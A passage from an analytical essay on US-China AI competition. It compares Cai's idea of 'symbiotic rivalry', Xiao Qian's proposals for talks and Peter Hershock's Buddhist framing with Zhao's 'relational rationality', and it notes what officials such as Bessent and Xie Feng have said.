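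Cai calls this a security dilemma, in which one side's protective measures look to the other like an attempt to gain an advantage. The United States restricts exports, China speeds up its own research, and China's progress makes the United States more anxious. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. But Chinese models have been only months behind, so the controls have not produced the lead that might make Washington feel safe. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the newest chip restrictions as a test of how much strain the improved relationship can bear.

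### Rivalry without Zhao's vocabulary

Cai calls the relationship "symbiotic competition", or "Symbiotic Rivalry" in her English rendering. She uses the term to argue against the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. In her view, AI makes such a conflict more likely in some ways, because it shifts power faster and makes each side's strength harder to judge, so each may fear that its chance to act is running out. But she believes three kinds of symbiosis hold the conflict back: the two economies depend on the same supply chains, both countries face dangers that neither can manage alone, and their researchers share software and ideas through open-source projects even when their governments barely talk.

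The economic part of this is a payoff linkage that nobody had to negotiate. It restrains a country only to the extent that harming the other also harms itself, and the dependence is lopsided. Cai herself cites estimates that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 per cent, and that America and its allies control over 90 per cent of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment. One side can use this kind of dependence to pressure the other. The linkage also weakens whenever either country replaces a foreign supplier with a domestic one, as both are trying to do.

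Cai also differs from Zhao in not asking either country to put reducing mutual harm ahead of its own gain. She expects hard competition within limits set by shared danger, and advises China to develop its own chips and models, help write the world's technical standards, and accumulate advantages inside the shared system. This is individual rationality with a long view, and it probably describes both governments' behavior better than relational rationality does.

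Xiao Qian's proposal to move beyond the race is similarly practical. Xiao wants the governments to discuss three subjects, and the talks now cover two of them, testing and communication. A government can accept this agenda without agreeing that AI is a public good, or that China is the one offering it.

### Hershock's Buddhist alternative

Peter Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, also starts from relationships but draws on Buddhism. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he distinguishes problems, where we know what we want but lack the means to get it, from predicaments, where our own values conflict and no technique can help until we decide what matters more to us. Verifying a limit on AI training is a problem, which better inspectors could help solve, but they cannot resolve the predicament of wanting both a safe technology and a lasting lead.

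Hershock also distinguishes variety, in which different things merely exist side by side, from diversity, in which they contribute to one another's flourishing. Zhao's "compatibility" is rather undemanding by the standard of diversity, because it requires only that different ways of life coexist. Confucian improvement comes closer to what Hershock wants.

Hershock's most useful challenge is about whose interests count. He worries that intelligent technology harms the people who use it by capturing their attention and doing for them what they would otherwise have learned to do. Even if the United States and China ended their race, trusted each other completely and shared the profits equally, their companies could still do this harm to everyone else. A bargain between the two governments may be a Confucian improvement for both and still make outsiders worse off.

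But Hershock's approach offers little help to a negotiator who doubts the other side's word. Changing what people value takes a long time, and a government that has resolved its own predicament in favour of safety still needs to know whether its rival has done the same.

### What officials say

Neither government appears to have used the terms "relational rationality" or "Confucian improvement" in an official text on AI. The September announcements refer only to "risks and benefits". In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", which China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has described as respectful, fair and reciprocal. Beijing's older slogans, "win-win cooperation" and "a community with a shared future for mankind", sound closer to Zhao's ideas, but they do not put avoiding harm ahead of gain or include the condition that one side may improve only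 if the other does.

A similar idea does not have to come from Zhao. Cai cites other Chinese scholars of international relations, Su Changhe and Jin Yingzhong, on symbiosis, and does not cite him. She also notes that *The Economist* had already described Niall Ferguson's account of Chinese and American finance as one of symbiotic rivalry. One of the statements closest to relational rationality came from US Treasury Secretary Bessent, who is unlikely to have got the idea from Zhao. Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that at a dinner in New York, where Xie also spoke, Bessent said the two countries' shared goals should come before their competing interests.
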